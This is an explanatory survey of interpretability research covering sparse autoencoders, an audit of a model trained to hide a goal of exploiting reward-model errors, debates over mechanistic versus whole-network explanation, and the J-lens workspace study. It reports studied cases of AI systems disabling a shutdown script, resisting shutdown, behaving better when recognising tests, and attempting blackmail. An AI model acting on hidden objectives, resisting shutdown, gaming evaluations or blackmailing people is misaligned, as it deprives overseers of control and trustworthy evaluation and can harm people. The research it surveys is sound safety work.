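But easier topics don't explain the whole improvement. The new latents scored nearly as well as prompting at including the concept, while latents with the old labels had scored well below it. Filtering latents by their effect on the output made only a modest difference. Latents chosen mainly because they correlated with a tag could therefore usually produce the topic as well as detect it. This is good evidence that some latents are features in the full sense, and it fits the view that bad labels partly explain the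 latents' low scores on AxBench.

Jørgensen and Hansen also had much more freedom to choose their concepts. They could keep whichever 50 pairs matched best, while Wu and colleagues needed a latent for every concept on a list. Jørgensen and Hansen's dictionaries each had about 131,000 latents, so 50 latents are about 0.04% of a dictionary. The success of these latents is little evidence that the others would work as well, or that the dictionary contains a latent for a topic someone needs.

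Using tags to choose latents keeps only some of the advantages of SAEs. The SAE still found the directions without topic labels, and one dictionary can serve many tags. But the researcher must already have a list of topics and thousands of labelled posts, which could also be used to compute a difference between averages or train a direction for the purpose. Latents selected this way also can't reveal a topic that nobody tagged. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents a form of "controlled damage" to the model, and see more use for it in checking labels than in commercial products.

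### Finding errors that nobody was looking for

The case for SAEs is stronger when researchers don't know what to label. The question-mark latent is one example, and Kantamneni and colleagues found two more, including one in a collection of human and AI-written texts. A single latent separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A classifier trained on this collection could therefore appear to recognise AI writing while relying only on the last character.

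The other example was a standard collection of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, but its activations often didn't match the labels. When the researchers read the mismatched sentences, they usually found that the label was wrong. They then used three language models to classify 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the original label for 25% of them.

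Linear probes could find both problems too. When run on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, the probe for AI writing was most active on punctuation, and the grammar probe also flagged mislabelled sentences. The latent was more accurate than the probe on sentences with wrong labels, presumably because the probe had learned from those labels and the SAE had not. The SAE was also more convenient, because a probe gives one direction that mixes everything useful for the task, while a dictionary separates the clues and often has labels ready to read. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read the data themselves.

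Social scientists have begun to use SAEs in a similar way to generate hypotheses from text. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes turning each document into a long list of latent activations and testing which of them are related to an outcome. For example, a researcher studying why some job advertisements attract more applicants could test thousands of properties without having to think of them first. The SAE was trained on other text, so its list of candidates doesn't depend on the data under study.

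Such a long list makes false discoveries likely. If none of 10,000 latents had any relation to the number of applicants, about 500 would still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. The paper therefore combines the search with methods for testing many hypotheses at once. A hypothesis that passes is a finding about job advertisements, which is useful for social science. It is only weak evidence about the network, because it could be correct even if the language model never used that latent for anything.

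### An audit of a model with a hidden goal

An audit is a more direct test because the unknown thing is in the network itself. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team at Anthropic gave a model a secret goal and four other teams investigated it. The goal concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The first team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing them.

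The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors. It began to exploit the other five as well, which suggested it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits. They also trained it not to admit this. Three of the four auditing teams could examine the model's weights and much of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

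| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data, SAEs allowed | An SAE latent | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data, SAEs allowed | Prompts that drew out odd behaviour, then an SAE latent | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Prompts that drew out keywords, then a search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

A researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which latents activated. One responded to descriptions of the invented errors. The text that activated it included the planted documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents the teams received, and seeing them made the rest of the audit easy for the researcher.

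Ninety minutes is a poor estimate of how long an SAE audit takes. Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with SAEs, but they split it in two because one person solved the problem before most of the others, who were in a later time zone, had woken up. Ninety minutes is therefore the best result among the people who had SAEs, and the rest of that group needed three times as many researcher-hours as the team without SAEs. The teams also differed in size and experience, so four results can't show which method is faster.

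Semantic search, a simpler tool, could also have replaced the SAE in the fastest solution. It uses vectors from a small language model to rank documents by how similar their meaning is to a query. Marks and colleagues later ran semantic search on the data with the prompts that had worked for the SAE teams, and found the same planted documents. They report that SAEs did better on some other prompts, but the people running these tests already knew the answer.

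Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than access to the network's insides. Team 3 could have examined the weights but only exchanged messages with the model and searched the data. Team 4 lacked the data and failed. The documents also stated the invented errors outright, which made the audit easier than it would be if the model had picked up its goal from many indirect influences. Semantic search might do much worse on such a goal because no document would reveal it. An SAE might too, since people interpret latents by reading the texts that activate them.

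### Explore first, then measure

The evidence supports using SAEs for exploration, especially for finding flaws in a dataset or suggesting where an audit should look. Once researchers have chosen a property and have examples of it, a linear probe usually takes less compute and detects it more reliably, and prompting or fine-tuning is better for controlling it. Smith and colleagues also point out that someone can explore a dataset with one model's SAE before using the data to train another model, without training a new SAE. The DeepMind team kept SAEs as a tool for this sort of work even as it moved its research effort elsewhere.

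Exploration also requires much less of a dictionary than the reductionist programme does. A latent that is active on only half of the relevant texts, or that disappears when someone retrains the SAE, can still lead an auditor to the right document. Success at exploration therefore supports the claim that some latents track real properties. Showing that the latents together make up the network's computation would require tasks where a missing or misplaced feature causes failure. The harmful-request task was one of these, and the SAE probes did worse on it than a single trained direction.

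## Should a large network be explained from its parts or from the whole?

The disappointing results of SAEs on practical tasks have led some researchers to question the strategy behind them, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is the wrong place to start with a large network, and that researchers should study broader patterns of activity instead. Some of its arguments are much stronger than others.

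### Is a network like the weather?

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe large networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components affect one another through weak, nonlinear connections. Complex systems have emergent properties, which their components lack. No single molecule has a temperature, for example. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution.

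The weather comparison depends on molecules being interchangeable, and the units in a trained network aren't. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 25 billion billion molecules, but meteorologists can describe it with a few averages, such as temperature and pressure, because swapping one nitrogen molecule for another changes nothing. In a network, an average over a whole layer would hide, for example, the few units that Llama-3.1-8B uses to add months.

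Biology is a better comparison because biologists work at many levels. In sickle-cell disease, a change to one amino acid in haemoglobin makes the molecules stick together after they release oxygen. This bends red blood cells into stiff crescents, which block small blood vessels and cause pain. The pain is a property of the whole patient, but its explanation includes that single amino acid. Emergence therefore doesn't rule out explaining a whole from its parts, as long as the explanation includes how the parts interact.

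Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that people often can't explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space and not the one beside it. They infer that a network's decisions may likewise have too many small causes to list. The parking example is weak evidence for this, because it shows only that introspection is limited. A researcher who could record and alter every neuron in the driver's brain might find the reasons for the choice. There might be thousands of them, as Hasson and colleagues would expect, but no one could tell without the recordings.

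### Can an explanation be much shorter than the network?

An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, roughly a billion times less. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could condense those weights into a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, engineers probably wouldn't have needed such a complicated model.

A short description surely cannot capture a whole large model. A model that can name the capital of every country and the dates of thousands of battles has to store those facts, and they would not fit in a paragraph. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording made a related point in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights that contain what it has learned. They concluded that such a network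 is far easier to understand through the code that produces it than through its connections or tuning curves.

But a short account of one behaviour doesn't require a short account of the whole model. A telephone directory with a million entries won't fit in a paragraph, but a sentence about alphabetical order explains how people find a number in it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives a similar example from language models in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses to an Anthropic study. His example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model completes in three steps:

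1. At the word "Jordan", the model combines the current word with the previous one, "Michael", to identify the person.
2. Layers of ordinary units retrieve what the model has learned about him, including basketball and Chicago. This happens before the text has mentioned a sport.
3. At the end of the sentence, the model picks out the retrieved fact that fits the question.

The model can use the same steps for thousands of athletes, but it has to store separate facts about each one, so listing the facts would take much longer than describing the steps.

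The claim that a short explanation would make a large model unnecessary also has a counterexample in the network that learned modular addition. A few directions were enough to explain that network, despite its many weights. A network can therefore be much bigger than a good description of what it does, perhaps because training finds a simple method more easily when there are many weights to adjust.

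It is harder to show that an explanation is complete. A researcher who says that the three steps explain the answer "basketball" must also claim that nothing else in the model would have changed it. However short the explanation, that is a claim about every weight. Researchers can test it by removing everything outside the proposed circuit, as they did with weight-sparse models, but only on the inputs they try. People may therefore be able to understand a behaviour in a few sentences without being able to prove that the explanation is complete.

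### What about the rare cases?

This gap matters most for inputs that nobody has tried. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases where simple rules fail, and that a compressed explanation drops these cases. An explanation that correctly describes 99.9% of a model's responses still gets 10,000 of every 10 million wrong, so its accuracy is little reassurance if the dangerous responses are among those 10,000.

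This is their strongest argument, and results from interpretability research support it. Anthropic's attribution graph could not show why a model refused a request in scrambled spelling. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests a general reason in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team suspects that some clear structure drives the main features of a network's behaviour, but that a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics also affects performance. It thinks researchers have succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the heuristics.

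Still, an explanation can predict rare cases that it was not built from. Gao and colleagues' account of how a small model counts brackets let them predict its errors on unusually long lists, which a summary of its usual behaviour would not have revealed. Descriptions of the whole have the same weakness as incomplete mechanisms, often to a greater degree. "This model refuses harmful requests" may be true nearly all the time, but it doesn't show where the exceptions are.

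### How bad is the record?

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience, describing the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". They mention the BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset, and the SAEs that did worse than simple probes. Another example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier's output. One popular kind hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the classifier with random values, so it could not have shown what the classifier had learned.

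In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. They found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but those components explained less of the model's performance when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

These methods did fail, but they had different aims. A saliency map doesn't divide a network into parts, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the network has understandable ones. The claim that no finding has lasted is also too strong. The trigonometric account of modular addition passed demanding tests, and other researchers have extended it. Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism of the practical benefits is stronger, because those benefits have been small for the effort involved.

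### Does the alternative avoid features?

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. A typical method finds the main direction in which a model's activations differ between, say, honest and dishonest statements.

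That direction is a feature, and researchers found the sentiment and refusal directions in much the same way. Representation engineering therefore still uses features, but fewer and coarser ones, which the experimenter usually chooses in advance. It takes less work because it doesn't need a complete dictionary of features or an account of how they interact. However, a coarse direction can combine things that a model may represent separately, such as judging a request harmful and refusing it.

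Hendrycks and Hiscott support their approach by pointing out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this to mean that the organisation of the parts matters more than any part alone. But a part can be important to explaining a system even if the system can work without it. An airliner with two engines can fly on one, and its engines are still an important part of explaining how it flies.

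The best argument for coarse directions is that they can solve problems quickly. The DeepMind team describes a case in which Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour in safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this awareness. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, and SAEs did no better.

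The experiment did not establish what the direction contained. If it included both awareness of being tested and something that restrains bad behaviour, removing it could have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but says researchers should check for it. Checking requires a more detailed description of the direction, which studying the network's parts is supposed to provide.

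### Should researchers aim for understanding or results?

Experiences like this one persuaded the DeepMind team to give up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team was disappointed by its own progress and that of others. The error in SAE reconstructions showed no sign of going away, and later layers compensated for damage to earlier ones, which made experiments hard to interpret. Most existing methods also worked poorly on models that write out long chains of reasoning or use tools over many steps. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only predicted, such as recognising when they were being tested, so there were more urgent things to study.

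The team calls its new approach pragmatic. Researchers choose a task on current models that stands in for a problem they expect with future ones, and measure progress by how well they do on that task. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

One of its examples is an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a series of maths problems on a computer. When the model learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions, since it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

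This was a quick and convincing answer for one model. But Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same instruction. The DeepMind team speculates that models trained for programming may treat the script as a puzzle, but it can't look inside those models to check.

Researchers who still aim for complete understanding object that if nobody knows why a fix works, nobody can tell when it will stop working, and future models may differ greatly from current ones. Outward behaviour may also fail to distinguish between explanations, for example whether a model shares its developers' aims or only pretends to. These researchers say they can measure progress too, for example by replacing a network's activations with the values that an explanation predicts and checking how much worse the network performs. Current methods score zero on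 the strictest tests of this kind. The much smaller circuits in weight-sparse models are the researchers' main evidence that improvement is possible.

Sceptics doubt that fully understanding a large model makes sense as a goal. Much of the information in such a model is detail about the world, and no person can keep it all in mind. Defenders could aim instead for reliable answers to specific questions about a model, but then their goal would be nearly the same as the pragmatists'. The two groups would still disagree about how much confidence an answer needs and how long researchers should work on a method before it proves useful.

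Critics of the pragmatic approach say its supporters measure success at a task and call this progress in interpretability. Methods that study a network's internals are slow and expensive, and they have to compete with methods that need only raise a score. If people use the score to decide which research continues, work that explains a network without improving anything will tend to disappear. The DeepMind team replies that the task can test understanding. For example, researchers might have to discover a model's hidden goal, or predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop the model from deceiving someone.

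This reply works for only some tasks. Someone who correctly predicts a model's behaviour in new situations has learned something about the model, because lucky guesses are unlikely to keep succeeding. But a person can subtract a direction and get the desired behaviour without learning much. The team describes the Sonnet result as an application rather than a gain in understanding.

### Explanations at several levels

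Philosophers of science often use the word "mechanism" more broadly than this debate does. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activity produces some effect, and each part can be a mechanism too. The heart is part of the mechanism of circulation, and is itself a mechanism made up of muscle cells and valves. An account of the whole and an account of the parts therefore describe the same system at different levels.

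Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook take this view in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024). They criticise a divide-and-conquer approach to explaining AI because it doesn't show how a trained system works as a whole, which people need to know to judge whether it is safe. They recommend mechanistic interpretability that uses the coordinated strategies life scientists use to discover how organisms function. For example, physiologists combine recordings, lesions and models of the same organ, and use each to correct the others. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject mechanistic interpretability for nearly the same reason that Kästner and Crook recommend it, that isolated pieces don't explain a complex system.

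Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat mechanistic interpretability as a natural science of formal systems. A trained network is a mathematical object whose numbers can all be inspected, but researchers still have to learn what it does by experiment, as biologists do with animals. On their account, a mechanistic explanation has to describe real causes inside the network and make claims that could be proved false. They also explicitly state the field's necessary assumption that people can understand the explanations networks contain. Whether that is true of a given network is an empirical question.

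The study of months in Llama-3.1-8B shows why both levels are needed. The circle of months suggested one method of addition, and researchers had to trace the parts to find that the model uses another. But a list of the units involved would be meaningless without the higher-level description that together they add numbers.

### The words a model is ready to say

Researchers at Anthropic took a more global approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). They drew on global workspace theory, which is about the whole brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. People can usually report conscious information in words, so the researchers looked for activity that a model is ready to put into words. They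 take no position on whether models have experiences.

Their tool is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same word and at later ones. The researchers average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer, h_final is a vector at the last layer, and J is a table of numbers that converts h into an estimate of its effect on h_final. The model's normal output step then turns Jh into a score for every token. Each token therefore has a direction, and a small push along it makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. The averaging picks out directions that have this effect in many contexts, not just in one sentence.

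A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so these directions together can fill the entire space. The researchers therefore define the J-space as all the points produced by adding together a small number of the directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive strength.

They tested its role with sentences such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 such prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

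These results might show only that the J-space is one of many places where the concept appears. To check, Gurnee and colleagues found the activation pattern for each unspoken concept without using the lens. As in their experiment on naming members of a category, they split the pattern into a part inside the J-space and the remainder. They then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

| Part swapped | Share of the pattern's variation | Answer changed as predicted |
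|---|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

The smaller part had most of the effect, and the larger part seems to have worked mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

The J-space matters much less for routine tasks. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position in a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice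 questions about as well as before.

### How much of the model does this describe?

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer. Earlier experiments on SAEs showed that variation is a poor measure of importance, but the rest of the activations clearly matter too. They include much of what the model needs to write grammatical text, for example. The character count that a model uses to place line breaks also stays outside the J-space until someone asks about it. Gurnee and colleagues have therefore described a part of the system that many other parts use, but far from the whole system.

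They also found it by methods from both sides of the debate. Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, they began with a property of the model's overall behaviour, its readiness to say something. From this they correctly predicted which kinds of task would suffer when they disrupted the J-space. But the J-space consists of directions that add up, each tied to a token, so it is a set of features. The researchers then looked for parts that carry these features between words. When they removed the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that seemed most specialised for this, the model could report an artificially inserted concept only 9% of the time, down from 54%. Removing the same number of heads at random did not reduce the rate.

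The lens often misses things. The researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, such as what a country's capital or language is. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swapping numbers worked poorly. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them with directions that the lens can't find. The lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, and it lists active concepts without showing how they relate to one another.

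These gaps matter for safety. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail someone, it did so in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed J-lens directions for ideas such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13. The lens had revealed something that was not visible in the model's ordinary behaviour. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as line-breaking does. The problem of rare and hidden cases therefore remains even with a higher-level description.

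The invited commentators accept the main finding to different degrees. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, call the result a landmark, but point out that brains sustain the contents of the workspace with loops of activity that the model largely lacks. Patrick Butlin and colleagues add that the theory describes a workspace connecting separate specialised modules, and that the study doesn't show the model has any. Without modules, it is less clear what it means to make information available to the whole system.

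Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of shared working memory compelling, and his team replicated the main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is less sure about the detailed claims. He considers the alternative that the model never computes "France" as a step towards "Paris", but combines general French associations with the requirement that the answer be a capital city. Swapping "France" would then change the answer only because it also changes those associations. Gurnee and colleagues have evidence against this, since swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. But in some of the Qwen prompts, the two swaps worked about equally well.

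Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but with many false alarms and omissions. He also distinguishes finding the variables in a computation from finding the algorithm that connects them. The J-lens finds the variables. It can show that "spider" is present and that changing it changes the answer, but not how the model got from webs to spiders or from spiders to eight. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified what puts a concept into the J-space, and finding out will probably require tracing the parts of the model that write to it.
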